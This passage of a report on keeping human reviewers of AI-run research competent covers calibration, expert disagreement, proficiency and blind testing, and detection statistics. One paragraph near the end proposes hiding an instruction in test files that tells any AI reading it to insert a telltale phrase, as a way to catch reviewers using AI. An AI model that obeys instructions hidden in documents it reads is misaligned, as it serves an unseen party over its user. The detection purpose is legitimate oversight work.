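### What experts' confidence reveals

In SciPredict, experts rated from 1 to 5 how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. Their predictions were correct about 5 percent of the time at the lowest rating and about 80 percent at the highest. The models were correct about 20 percent of the time whatever rating they gave. In BrainBench, experts were also more accurate when they were more confident.

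Sehwag and colleagues and Luo and colleagues both say people were calibrated because they were more confident in answers that were more likely to be right. Calibration also requires the level of confidence to match how often people are right. A reviewer who is right 60 percent of the time when 90 percent sure, and 70 percent when 99 percent sure, would show the same pattern while being badly overconfident. A company that wants to measure calibration should ask reviewers for their confidence as a percentage, because a rating of 4 out of 5 is not a probability.

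A reviewer's confidence is valuable if it tracks accuracy, even when the reviewer is less accurate than the AI checker. In BrainBench, people and models mostly found different questions hard. Luo and colleagues report that combining human and machine judgements gave better results than either alone. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* describes a way to do this using the confidence of each. If reviewers became just as sure of their wrong answers as of their right ones, a company that combined verdicts this way would lose much of the benefit.

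### Do people notice their own decline?

People who can tell which of their answers are shaky may still misjudge how good they are. BrainBench participants also rated their expertise on each question. Answers in the top fifth for self-rated expertise were right 66.2 percent of the time, compared with 63.4 percent overall. That difference could be due to chance, so a company would learn little by asking reviewers how expert they are.

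People can also misjudge how AI affects their work. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks, and AI was allowed on a randomly chosen subset. They expected AI to make them 24 percent faster, and afterwards believed it had made them 20 percent faster, but they took 19 percent longer when they could use it. METR later ran a follow-up with newer tools, but its estimates were unreliable because some developers avoided taking part or held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR thought that AI was by then probably speeding developers up.

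The 2025 slowdown is therefore a poor guide to current tools, but the trial still shows that skilled people can misjudge whether AI helps or hinders them. The trial measured speed, and people may be better or worse at judging their ability to find flaws. The follow-up also points to a risk for companies that test reviewers without their checker. If the reviewers who depend on it most avoid the test, the average score will be too high.

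In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), Hümmer, Durner and colleagues surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over six months. By the third survey, 95.7 percent used AI daily, up from 52.4 percent in the first. Each survey included four mathematical problems, from a simple percentage to an optimisation task. Accuracy fell from 95.2 percent on the easiest problem to 47.8 percent on the hardest, where participants' belief that their answers were correct exceeded their accuracy by 34.6 percentage points. They were less sure that they could prove the answers correct, which suggests they had some sense of their limits.

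This evidence is weak. The three surveys had 21, 36 and 23 participants, and some people dropped out while others joined, so changes between surveys may just reflect different people. That includes the fall in accuracy from 95.2 to 47.8 percent, which correspond to 20 of 21 people and 11 of 23. There was no comparison group without AI. Only people who had used ChatGPT on a problem rated whether the answer was correct, so the gap between belief and accuracy may also compare different groups. Hümmer and colleagues say their results are exploratory and cannot establish causes.

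Neither study followed people's unaided skill over time and asked whether they noticed a change. A company could do this by having reviewers predict their score before each test. If a reviewer predicts 80 percent on two tests but scores 80 percent and then 60 percent, they have not noticed the decline. The company should record each prediction before revealing the score, since people may later remember having expected a bad result.

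Reviewers may not notice that they are now right only 60 percent of the time when they are 80 percent confident, because they get no feedback on this in their daily work. Telling them their test results could help them correct their confidence, even if it does not restore their skill. Reviewers who know they have got worse can ask for a second opinion instead of continuing to approve work alone.

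## What does disagreement with independent experts show?

A company can check its reviewers without building a test by asking independent experts to judge a sample of the work the reviewers have already judged. If the experts and reviewers begin to disagree more often, the reviewers may have lost skill. But competent researchers often disagree, and experts who rely on the same AI tools as the reviewers could lose skill along with them.

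The company should draw the sample at random from everything the reviewers judged, including work they rejected. If it sends out only approved work, it learns nothing about false alarms. The experts need the same material the reviewers had, but not the reviewers' verdicts, which might sway them.

### How often competent reviewers disagree

The best evidence comes from conferences that had two committees judge the same papers. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS picked about a tenth of its 1,678 submissions at random and gave them to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that, of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, or 25.9 percent. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

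NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, without telling the committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on whether to accept 203 papers, or 23.0 percent. Committees accepting papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35.1 percent. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) gives 95 percent confidence intervals of 19.2 to 32.6 percent for the first experiment and 20.2 to 25.8 percent for the second. The intervals overlap, so there is no sign that reviewing had become less consistent, although annual submissions had grown more than fivefold.

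In a smaller experiment at the 2018 European Symposium on Algorithms (ESA), two 12-member committees judged the same 51 papers. Each accepted 11, and together they accepted 15 different papers, according to the University of Freiburg. They therefore disagreed on 8 of the 51, or 16 percent. Hannah Bast, who ran the experiment, writes in *PART 1*, published in Communications of the ACM, that neither committee considered accepting a paper that the other had clearly rejected. But of nine papers that one committee clearly accepted, the other rejected four.

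Huang estimates from public review scores that two committees at ICLR, another large AI conference, would have disagreed on 20 to 25 percent of papers between 2017 and 2025, with no robust trend. When Huang checked the method against the 2021 experiment, it somewhat understated disagreement.

Much of this disagreement has little to do with skill. Beygelzimer and colleagues got feedback from senior committee members on 99 of the 203 split papers. Respondents considered the paper borderline in 48 percent of the responses and stood by their own committee's verdict in 45 percent. Sometimes one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof. Conference reviewers also judge novelty and importance, and Cortes and Lawrence attribute about half of the variation in reviewers' scores to personal opinion.

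A company that asks only whether a result is reliable should probably see less disagreement than NeurIPS did. It can find its own normal level by having pairs of experts judge the same experiments separately every year. A rise in disagreement between reviewers and experts suggests that the reviewers have changed only if it is larger than any rise in disagreement among the experts. With 200 experiments a year, disagreement would also have to rise from 23 to about 32 percent before chance became an unlikely explanation.

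### Agreement corrected for chance

Two people who accept nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they judge at random. Suppose that two reviewers each accept 90 of 100 papers and agree on 86:

| | Second reviewer accepts | Second reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **First reviewer accepts** | 83 | 7 |
| **First reviewer rejects** | 7 | 3 |

If each had picked 90 papers at random, both would have accepted about 81 (0.9 × 0.9) and both would have rejected about 1 (0.1 × 0.1), so they would have agreed on 82 by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved:

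κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.22, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. These reviewers agree on 86 percent of papers but on few of the rejections, which matter most if the aim is to find flaws.

The same calculation gives a kappa of about 0.33 for NeurIPS in 2014, 0.34 in 2021 and roughly 0.5 for the small ESA experiment. A low rate of disagreement can be misleading. If NeurIPS had accepted only the papers its 2021 committees chose to highlight, the two committees would have disagreed on 48 of 882 papers, about 5 percent. But kappa would have been only 0.08, because one committee chose 29 papers and the other 25, with 3 in common.

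Kappa can fall even when nobody's skill has changed. In the table below, a reviewer and an expert judge the same 1,000 experiments. At first, 10 percent of the experiments are flawed, and each person has a hit rate of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. Their mistakes are assumed to be unrelated.

| | Only the expert flags | Only the reviewer flags | Disagreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
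| At first | 97 | 97 | 19.4% | 0.31 |
| Reviewer's hit rate falls to 40% | 129 | 89 | 21.8% | 0.15 |
| AI system improves, 4% of work flawed | 93 | 93 | 18.6% | 0.17 |
| Both hit rates fall to 40% | 105 | 105 | 21.0% | 0.07 |

Halving the reviewer's hit rate raises disagreement by only 2.4 points, because most disagreements come from false alarms on sound work. The same decline cuts kappa by half, but kappa falls almost as far when the AI system improves, so a company that tracked only kappa could mistake an improvement in the AI for a loss of reviewer skill.

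### Which way the verdicts differ

The first two columns of the table help to tell these cases apart. When the reviewer loses skill, the disagreements become lopsided, with the expert flagging more work that the reviewer passed, but they stay balanced when the AI system improves. The imbalance could also mean that the reviewer has become more reluctant to flag anything, so the company needs to find out whether the expert or the reviewer was right.

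An expert's verdict cannot by itself settle whether a reviewer is right. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, used an AI system to check reviewers' claims about 101 papers from the 2021 experiment against the papers themselves. The papers clearly contradicted 18.2 percent of the concrete claims, such as claims that a comparison was missing. Claims that both committees had made were no more likely to hold up than the rest. Some of the contradicted claims may have been right at the time, because the AI system read the final versions, to which authors could have added what was missing.

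A third person should therefore investigate each disagreement, for example by rerunning the code or searching for conversations that appear in both the training and the test data. These investigations also make a decline in the reviewer's skill easier to see. In the table, when the reviewer's hit rate halves, the real flaws that only the expert finds rise from 16 to 48, while false alarms stay the same.

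The company should also record what its AI checker concluded. A reviewer who sided with a wrong verdict from the checker may have deferred to it, whereas one who was wrong when the checker was right made the mistake alone. Suppose that a company samples 400 experiments in each of two years and establishes the right verdict for all of them:

| | First year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Checker wrong | 40 | 20 |
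| Reviewer sided with the wrong checker | 16 | 14 |
| Checker right | 360 | 380 |
| Reviewer erred alone | 18 | 19 |
| Reviewer's errors in total | 34 | 33 |

The total number of errors has barely changed, and reviewers are still wrong about 5 percent of the time when the checker is right. But they have become half as effective at correcting the checker's mistakes. They corrected 24 of 40 (60 percent) in the first year and only 6 of 20 (30 percent) in the later year.

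This could be deference, lost skill or the checker's improvement, since a better checker's remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. To find out, the company can have reviewers record a verdict before they see the checker's. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) recommends this order for conference reviewing, to keep the AI from anchoring people's judgement. If reviewers flag a flaw and then withdraw the objection when the checker approves the work, they are deferring.

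An experiment at NeurIPS 2026 comes close to this kind of comparison. For each paper, the conference randomly assigns consenting reviewers to work unaided, with an AI assistant, or with an assistant and structured guidance on using it. It logs everything reviewers ask the assistant, and senior committee members assess the results without knowing which reviews had AI help.

### Estimating the flaws that both people missed

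A second review can also help a company estimate how many flaws neither person found. Unlike error seeding, this requires no planted flaws. Suppose that a reviewer finds 12 flaws in a set of experiments, an expert finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. Together they have found 16. The expert found 6 of the reviewer's 12, or half. If the expert finds half of all flaws, then the 10 on the expert's list are half of the total, so about 20 exist and 4 were missed. In general:

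total flaws = found by the first × found by the second ÷ found by both

Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. They catch, mark and release some animals, then see how many of the next catch have marks. The method also gives a reviewer's hit rate without an answer key. The reviewer found 6 of the 10 flaws the expert found, which suggests a hit rate of 60 percent, and the company can track that rate from year to year.

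As with error seeding, small numbers make the estimate rough and false alarms distort it. If the two lists had 5 flaws in common, the estimated total would be 24, with 7 missed by both people, but with 7 in common it would be about 17, with 2 missed. The two people also need to look for the same things. If one reads the code and the other reads the statistics, their lists will hardly overlap, and the estimate will be much too high.

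Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. Suppose there are also 10 flaws of a kind that neither person knows how to look for, such as a subtle fault in a new training method. Their lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 20, but there would be 30 flaws and they would have missed 14. The estimate is also too low when some flaws are obvious and others obscure, because both people find the obvious ones and their lists overlap more than their skill justifies.

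Liu and colleagues applied a related method for larger groups to 298 papers from the 2021 experiment. Each paper typically had seven or eight reviewers, who together raised an average of 27 distinct issues. Of these issues, 81 percent came from only one reviewer each. Liu and colleagues estimated that with enough reviewers from the same pool, the total for a typical paper would have reached about 90 issues, and that a single reviewer raises around 6 percent of them. Many of the issues were matters of opinion, so this does not mean that a single reviewer misses 94 percent of real flaws. The estimate also leaves out anything that nobody in the pool would raise.

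### When the experts decline too

Cortes and Lawrence warn that "consistency does not imply correctness." If two committees both chose papers by counting their references, they would agree perfectly but choose badly. Reviewers and experts who relied on the same AI checker could also agree and be wrong. If both copied all of its verdicts, kappa would be 1 and neither would catch the flaws the checker missed.

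Even a joint decline without copying is hard to detect. In the table of 1,000 experiments, when both hit rates fall to 40 percent, disagreement is only 1.6 points higher than at first and the splits stay balanced. Kappa falls, but it would also fall if the AI system improved.

A shared tool can also make the estimate of missed flaws too low. Suppose that 20 flaws exist and that the reviewer and the expert again find 12 and 10, but the tool has led them both to many of the same flaws, so 9 are on both lists. Together they have found 13 flaws, and the formula gives an estimated total of 13.3. The company would conclude that they had missed almost nothing, when they had missed 7.

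Reviewers at AI conferences appear to be becoming less independent. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) used an AI model to list the problems each review raised and match them across reviews of the same paper. The overlap between two reviews at ICLR rose from 12.0 percent for the 2026 conference to 21.3 percent for 2027. Reviews raised about seven problems each in both years, but a third review added 5.46 new ones in 2027, down from 6.12 in 2026. Across both years, pairs of reviews that a detector flagged as written or edited by AI overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than unflagged pairs for the same paper.

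Gusev does not claim that AI use caused the rise. Overlap between unflagged reviews also increased, from 10.8 to 14.5 percent, and AI models measured the overlap and, as Gusev states, wrote the paper's code and text. More overlap is not necessarily bad, since an AI tool might help several reviewers notice the same real flaw. Gusev also cites a randomised trial at ICML 2026 in which allowing limited AI use left scores and decisions almost unchanged. That is some reassurance about the immediate effect, but a trial at a single conference cannot show how years of use affect reviewers' skill.

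### Keeping the experts independent

One remedy is a panel of experts who still design, code and run experiments by hand. In the study of airline pilots, recent practice predicted performance better than total experience, which suggests that hands-on work would help preserve the experts' skill. The panel would be expensive, because its members would spend much of their time on work that AI could do faster. They should also review plenty of AI-run research, because they might otherwise lack experience of its typical flaws.

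Panel members might use AI even if they promise not to. According to the forum post *AI's latest casualty*, ICML rejected about 500 submissions in 2026 because reviewers connected with them, also about 500, had broken a ban on using AI in their reviews. The company could have the panel work on computers without access to AI models. Having the members work separately is not enough on its own. The five people who checked published results for Wang and colleagues used separate servers and could not share scripts, but all of them could use coding agents. If the agents misread an experiment in the same way, all five people might have repeated the mistake.

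Verdicts archived before the tools arrived cannot decline in quality, so a company could give today's reviewers some old experiments and compare their verdicts with those that experts gave at the time. The 2021 NeurIPS experiment provides a public archive of this kind, with both committees' reviews of every duplicated paper that was accepted and some that were not. If today's reviewers disagreed with each committee much more than the committees disagreed with each other on the same papers, something would have changed since 2021.

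Reviewers might disagree with the original verdicts on older papers because the field has changed, not because they have lost skill. A method that looked sound in 2021 may now have known problems, and a reviewer would be right to object to it. Reviewers may also remember the papers, and AI models have probably seen them in training. Using unpublished experiments from the company's own files would avoid these last two problems, if the company kept the original verdicts and the reasons for them. But testing reviewers on past work by people cannot show whether they can find the newer kinds of flaws that AI systems introduce.

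Experts from other institutions are less likely to share a company's habits or its interest in approving the work, but they may still use the same few AI models. Pangram, a company that detects AI-written text, estimated that 21 percent of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were written entirely by AI, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). Even reviewers who use different models may not be independent. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found that AI reviews of a paper resemble one another more than human reviews do. Companies will also be reluctant to show unpublished research to outsiders, who may work for competitors.

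The company should also test whichever experts it chooses. It can mix experiments with planted flaws into the sample it sends them and track how many of the flaws they find without AI help. If the share they find falls from 70 to 50 percent, their steady agreement with the reviewers is no longer reassuring.

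## Do proficiency checks reflect everyday work?

Several professions test the people who check things for a living, and their scores only partly reflect their everyday work. British mammogram readers with unusually low scores on a compulsory test also find slightly fewer cancers in real patients. In the 1970s, American laboratories made more mistakes on samples they believed came from patients than on identical samples they knew were tests. Flaws are also rarer in everyday work than in most tests, and people miss a larger share of flaws when they are rare.

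| People tested | Test | How often | Do they know it is a test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK breast-screening readers | 60 mammogram cases | Twice a year | Yes |
| US staff who read cervical smears | Slides with an agreed diagnosis | Periodically | Yes |
| US reactor operators | Operating test | Every year | Yes |
| Forensic analysts in Houston | Mock cases among real ones | About 5 percent of casework | Not unless they spot it |

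An announced test measures how well reviewers can evaluate research, but measuring how well they do it in everyday work requires a blind test, which they take for ordinary work. A reviewer who does well on the announced test and badly on the blind one has kept the skill but is not using it, perhaps because of haste or deference to an AI checker.

### Test scores and real patients

Readers in the UK's breast-screening programme examine mammograms (breast X-rays) and decide which women to recall for further tests. All of them must take part in a scheme called PERFORMS, according to the official *Guidance for breast screening mammographers*. Each PERFORMS case set has 60 cases and includes more difficult cancers than readers would normally see (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023, *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening*). Readers learn immediately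 how their decisions compare with those of an expert panel, according to PERFORMS. The organisers discourage trainees from taking part because the cases are meant to challenge people who already do the job.

The programme needs a test because cancer is so rare that it takes years to learn much from a reader's own record. *Screening Mammography* (Soh, Lee and colleagues, 2013) reports about seven cancers per 1,000 women. The official guidance, *Breast screening*, says readers must report at least 5,000 cases a year, of which 4,000 should come from screening.

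In *Relationship Between Mammography Readers Real-life Performance and Performance in a Test set*, Chen, James and colleagues (2020) compared the PERFORMS test results of 452 readers in England with their results on real patients. Readers who found more cancers in the test also tended to find more in the clinic, and those who recalled more cases in the test recalled more women. Readers with unusually poor test scores found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.9 for everyone else.

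The link between test scores and everyday cancer detection is probably real, but it may be weak. With 452 readers, a correlation of only about 0.16 would be as statistically significant as the one observed. Among readers with 4,000 screening cases a year, an outlier would find about 29 cancers and other readers about 32. That count typically varies by about five from year to year by chance, so a supervisor could not identify a poor reader from one year's record. The programme can use the test to decide which readers deserve a closer look, but not to estimate how many cancers any one of them misses.

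A much smaller study, *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection*, looked at how 41 readers' detection rates changed around the year they first took a test. Readers with a higher hit rate in the test improved more in the clinic (correlation 0.69), but readers with fewer false alarms improved less (−0.53). Some of the improvement may therefore have come from readers who started recalling more women, which finds more cancers without any gain in skill.

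Soh and colleagues tested ten Australian readers on mammograms they had already judged in the clinic, 200 for each reader. Agreement between their clinic and test judgments was 0.69 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. Five other readers took one test twice, and agreement between their two attempts was 0.77, so agreement between clinic and test was close to the highest that could be expected. It was lowest when the test left out the patient's earlier mammograms. Reviewers of AI research who normally have the code, the logs and the previous experiments should have them in a test too.

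The readers did somewhat better in the test than in the clinic, apparently because they found more cancers. But the test's design would tend to produce this improvement even if the readers tried no harder. Each reader had originally missed about half of the cancers in their set, so their hit rate on those cancers in the clinic was close to 50 percent however good they were. A reader who normally finds 80 percent of cancers would probably find more than half of the cancers in the set on a second attempt.

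*The "laboratory" effect* (2008) reports the opposite result. Nine radiologists did significantly better in the clinic than when they read the same mammograms for an experiment. Soh and colleagues suggest that in two earlier studies with similar results, readers had help in the clinic that the test lacked, such as detection software or extra images. People may also concentrate less when no patient depends on the answer. A company therefore can't assume that its reviewers will always do better on an announced test than in everyday work, especially if they regard the test as a chore.

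### Announced and blind tests on the same samples

The most direct comparison of proficiency tests with everyday work is nearly fifty years old. In *Comparison of laboratory performance with blind and mail-distributed proficiency testing samples*, LaMotte, Guerrant and colleagues (1977) added drugs to urine samples and sent them to hospital administrators and methadone centres, who forwarded them to their laboratories as if they came from patients. The same laboratories received identical samples by post as part of an official testing programme. According to *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019), the laboratories missed drugs more often in the disguised samples and more often reported drugs that were not there.

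The samples were identical, so the disguised ones cannot have been harder to analyse. The laboratories may have given the official samples to their best analysts or run them more than once. Similarly, a reviewer who knows they are being tested could spend six hours on an experiment that would normally get one hour.

Later studies reached similar conclusions. In *Laboratory evaluation and assistance efforts*, Boone, Hansen and colleagues (1982) concluded that laboratories that do well on samples sent by post do not necessarily do good routine work. In *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing*, Davis, Hawks and Blanke (1988) tested 50 commercial laboratories with both announced and blind samples and found that they apparently missed more drugs in the blind ones. The size of the gap is uncertain because Davis and colleagues had serious difficulty running the blind tests and comparing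 them with the announced ones. All three studies tested laboratories rather than individuals, and none involved judging research. Even so, a company has good reason not to treat a score on an announced test as its everyday detection rate.

Blind testing may also improve the work it measures. People who know that any item could be a test have a reason to be careful with every item. Hundl and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that blind testing could reduce errors by as much as 46 percent, depending on people's biases and the penalties they face. A company that stopped its blind tests could lose some of that care and its means of noticing the decline.

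### Mock cases at a crime laboratory

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which works mainly for the city's police, began blind testing in 2015. Its analysts still take the announced tests required for accreditation. For the blind tests, a separate quality team uses a fake-name website to invent suspects, obtains real police case numbers and submits evidence for which it already knows the correct result, such as blood with a measured amount of alcohol. Staff volunteers supply fingerprints, which the team registers under aliases in a local database.

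By the end of 2018, the laboratory had completed 901 of these cases, all satisfactorily. Its analysts had spotted 51 of them. In another 40, firearms examiners knew they were giving a second opinion, though they hadn't seen the first. The other 810 apparently passed for ordinary work. Even with no failures in 810 cases, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.4 percent. In firearms, which had only 25 disguised cases, it could be as high as 11 percent.

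The results of a proficiency check also depend on which answers the laboratory counts as satisfactory. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) describes 51 cases in which examiners compared bullets and cartridge cases to decide whether the same gun had fired them. The examiners never matched items from different guns or ruled out a match between items from the same gun. But they called 106 of the 143 comparisons of items from different guns inconclusive, and 119 of the 386 comparisons of items from the same gun. The laboratory counts an inconclusive verdict as satisfactory when the marks are too poor to decide. It had deliberately included hard cases, so these shares may be higher than in its normal work.

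A reviewer who answered "needs more checking" to every AI-run experiment would have a clean record. Before each test, a company should therefore write down which items a competent reviewer should be able to settle, then report undecided verdicts separately. In Houston, managers did not consistently record which comparisons they expected to be inconclusive, and Neuman and colleagues say this made the results hard to analyse.

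The firearms results also provide little evidence about any individual examiner, because two examiners agreed on each comparison and the 51 cases were spread across 11 examiners and five and a half years. One person was the first examiner in 11 cases, while two people were the first examiner in only one case each.

Analysts spotted mock cases from a variety of clues. The handwriting on a form was too neat for a police officer, or a crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would hold it. One examiner recognised a gun from the laboratory's own collection. Another guessed correctly because a gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it. Analysts pay a dollar for a wrong guess. If they are right, they get a coffee-shop gift card and have to explain how they knew, which helps the quality team disguise mock cases better.

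Reviewers of AI research might recognise a test from similar clues, such as an experiment nobody had asked for, files all created on the same afternoon, or missing agent logs. The company could copy Houston's reward for spotting tests, but it should score separately any items that reviewers spotted, because the test was no longer blind for them. However, Hundl and colleagues say the reward made analysts hyperaware of the programme, and a reviewer looking for signs of a test may spend less time looking for flaws.

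Blind cases also test the steps before and after the expert's judgement. In one case, a form asked for fingerprint work on a packet of drugs, but both the supervisor and the analyst missed the ticked box, so the laboratory added a third check. An announced test that began with the packet on the analyst's desk would not have exposed the oversight. At an AI company, a blind item could show that a reviewer's rejection of an experiment never reached the agents waiting for the verdict.

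The quality team made mistakes too. It contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine, and the analyst correctly reported both drugs although the answer key listed only cocaine. Supplies cost little apart from the blood samples, but Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme like this needs at least two full-time staff. A company would probably spend more, because faking a convincing experiment takes longer than preparing a drug sample.

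### When flaws are rare

People miss a larger share of the things they search for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. This happens partly because people want more evidence before reporting something they rarely see, and partly because they stop searching sooner.

Most tests contain far more targets than ordinary work does. In an Australian test for mammogram readers, 20 of the 60 cases showed cancer, according to *Personal and Network Dynamics in Performance of Knowledge Workers*. That is nearly 50 times the rate in screening, which is seven cancers per 1,000 women. The organisers have little choice, because a set of 60 typical cases would usually contain no cancer.

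Suppose that half of the experiments in a company's test are flawed, and a reviewer catches 80 percent of the flawed experiments and wrongly flags 10 percent of the sound ones. In daily work, only one experiment in 100 is flawed. After weeks without seeing a flaw, the reviewer becomes reluctant to object and flags only 2 percent of sound experiments. The reviewer's sensitivity index is still 2.12, but they now catch only about 53 percent of the flawed experiments. From the test, the company would expect the reviewer to miss 20 of every 100 flawed experiments, but the reviewer misses about 47.

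This would happen even if reviewers lost no skill, and practice would not necessarily fix it. It could also get worse as AI systems improve, because reviewers who see fewer flaws may catch a smaller share of them.

If one experiment in 100 is flawed, a test with a realistic share of flaws would be far too long, because including 20 flawed experiments would require 1,980 sound ones. It is more practical to measure the sensitivity index with the announced test, since the index depends less on how common flaws are, and to estimate the everyday hit rate from blind items placed sparsely in real work.

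But blind items make flaws more common. If one real experiment in 100 is flawed and the company adds five flawed test items for every 100 real ones, reviewers will see 6 flaws in 105 experiments, nearly six times the natural rate. Their hit rate will then be somewhat higher than it would be if they saw only real experiments. Airports use this effect. Their X-ray machines can insert images of weapons into pictures of passengers' real bags, which tests the screeners and also gives them something to find on days when nobody brings a weapon. The company could vary the number of blind items from month to month to see how much the hit rate depends on it.

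### Short tests and unequal items

In the United States, federal law requires periodic tests of the pathologists and technicians who check cervical smears for signs of cancer. *Digital Imaging in Cytopathology* describes how the College of American Pathologists prepares slides for one such testing programme. At least three referees examine each slide, and the college then tries it out on at least 20 people.

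Slides with the same official diagnosis can differ greatly in difficulty. *Scientific issues related to the cytology proficiency testing regulations*, a critique of the tests, cites a study of three slides whose correct answer was the same mild abnormality. Examinees answered correctly 92 and 94 percent of the time on two of the slides, but only 66.7 percent of the time on the third. By law, test sets should be comparable, and the critique argues that unequal slides make a test unfair to examinees who get the hard ones.

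The problem is worst in short tests. Suppose a test has ten slides and people need at least nine right to pass. Someone with a 92 percent chance of getting each slide right passes 81 percent of the time. If two of the slides are like the hard slide instead, the same person passes only 61 percent of the time.

Chance alone also causes many wrong results, even if all of the items are equally hard:

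| Chance of getting each item right | Passes with 9 of 10 | Passes with 36 of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 91% | 95% |
| 90% | 74% | 63% |
| 80% | 38% | 8% |

The ten-item test fails about one in eleven of the strongest group and passes more than a third of the weakest. The longer test is much better at screening out weak reviewers, but it can't reliably classify someone whose ability is right at the pass mark.

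Allowing retakes protects competent reviewers but also makes it easier for weak ones to pass. Someone who gets 80 percent of items right has a 76 percent chance of passing the ten-item test at least once in three attempts. The company can avoid this by combining the results of all attempts instead of counting only the best one, so that three ten-item tests work like one 30-item test.

### Required practice and failed checks

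US reactor operators must pass an operating test every year, but regulators do not rely on the test alone. Gan and Gan report that licensed operators stay active only if they work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Operators also rehearse specified emergencies every year, on a simulator where necessary. Airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the previous 90 days.

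Rules like these cover the months between tests, when a skill can fade unmeasured. A company could require its reviewers to design, code and run a small experiment by hand every quarter, and supervise the reviews of anyone who missed a quarter until they caught up. The company would need records of who had actually done the work. In 2016, government auditors found that the US aviation regulator was not well placed to determine how often pilots flew manually, although it had encouraged manual flying since 2013.

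Practice requirements can also fail to maintain the skill they are meant to protect. Reading 5,000 mammograms a year exercises the skill that the programme needs, because each reader has to reach a verdict. Approving 5,000 experiments that an AI checker has already passed might exercise almost no skill. Gan and Gan similarly argue that neither the hours spent on a training course nor the number of human approvals shows that anyone has learned to find errors.

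The consequences of failing affect how honestly reviewers take the test. If a single low score could end a reviewer's career, reviewers would have a strong reason to share answers or get help from an AI system. A short test is also too imprecise to justify such a penalty. After a low score, a company could instead have a second person check the reviewer's approvals until a longer test gives a more reliable result. This would protect the research immediately and do little harm to a competent reviewer who scored low by chance.

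The European Union's AI Act requires the people who oversee high-risk AI systems to be competent, but Gan and Gan note that it does not specify how they should stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how to verify that they would still be competent when an automated tool is unavailable.

### Keeping the test free of AI help

A test of unaided detection is hard to keep blind. If the company switches off the AI checker for one experiment, the reviewer will guess that the experiment is a test. If it leaves the checker on, the result may reflect the checker's performance.

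One solution is to have reviewers record a verdict on every experiment, real or not, before the checker's report appears. Another is to switch the checker off for all work on randomly chosen days, as the Polish hospitals did with their colonoscopy tool, and to include some of the test items on those days. This would also give reviewers some unaided practice. However, real work on those days would lack the checker's protection, so the checker should examine it afterwards.

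Neither approach stops a reviewer from privately using AI, as hundreds of ICML reviewers did despite a ban. Announced tests can take place on computers without access to AI models, but only software that could judge the experiment for reviewers needs to be removed. They should keep their ordinary software, such as tools for running code and searching files, because the test would otherwise measure how well they manage without it.

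For blind tests, the company could hide an instruction in the test file telling any AI system that reads it to include an unusual phrase in its answer. A review containing that phrase almost certainly came from an AI system. But this would catch only reviewers who copied the answer, not those who rewrote the AI's list of flaws in their own words. Some AI systems might also ignore the instruction or warn the reviewer about it.

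The company could also choose experiments that common AI models misjudge in the same distinctive way, such as by objecting to a correct statistical test. A reviewer who raised that objection on one experiment might have made the mistake without AI, but one who repeated the models' mistakes on five experiments out of six would probably be using the models.

Software meant to recognise AI-written text is riskier. If 80 reviewers each wrote 22 test reviews a year without any help, a detector that mislabelled 1 percent of human writing would lead to about 18 false accusations a year. It also wouldn't show who found the flaw, since a reviewer might find it alone and use AI only to tidy the prose. A short conversation would be better evidence, because reviewers who found overlapping training and test data themselves should be able to open the code, point to the line responsible and explain what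 made them look there.

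## How soon would a decline be caught, and how many errors would pass first?

Suppose a reviewer who used to find 80 percent of planted flaws now finds only 60 percent. A company that plants five flaws a month would typically need about five or six months to notice the decline. If ten serious real flaws arrive each month, the reviewer would miss around 20 in that time, twice as many as at the old rate.

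The rest of this section builds on an invented case. The reviewer judges 100 real experiments a month, ten of them seriously flawed, and spends an hour on each. Real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, and at first nobody else checks the work. The reviewer wrongly flags 5 percent of sound experiments both before and after the hit rate falls, so the fall reflects worse detection rather than a changed threshold for flagging.

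### A fixed test

The company could wait until the reviewer has seen a set number of planted flaws, then raise an alarm if they missed too many. It has to choose how often it will tolerate a needless alarm, meaning one about a reviewer who has not changed, and how often it wants to catch a real decline. With a 5 percent risk of a needless alarm and an 80 percent chance of catching the decline, the number of planted flaws it needs is approximately:

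n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

Here p₀ is the old hit rate and p₁ the new one, and 1.645 and 0.842 come from the two chosen risks. For a fall from 80 to 60 percent, n is 29, and the company would raise the alarm if the reviewer missed ten or more. Collecting 29 planted flaws takes nearly six months. In that time the reviewer also receives 58 real flaws and misses about 23, compared with 12 at the old rate.

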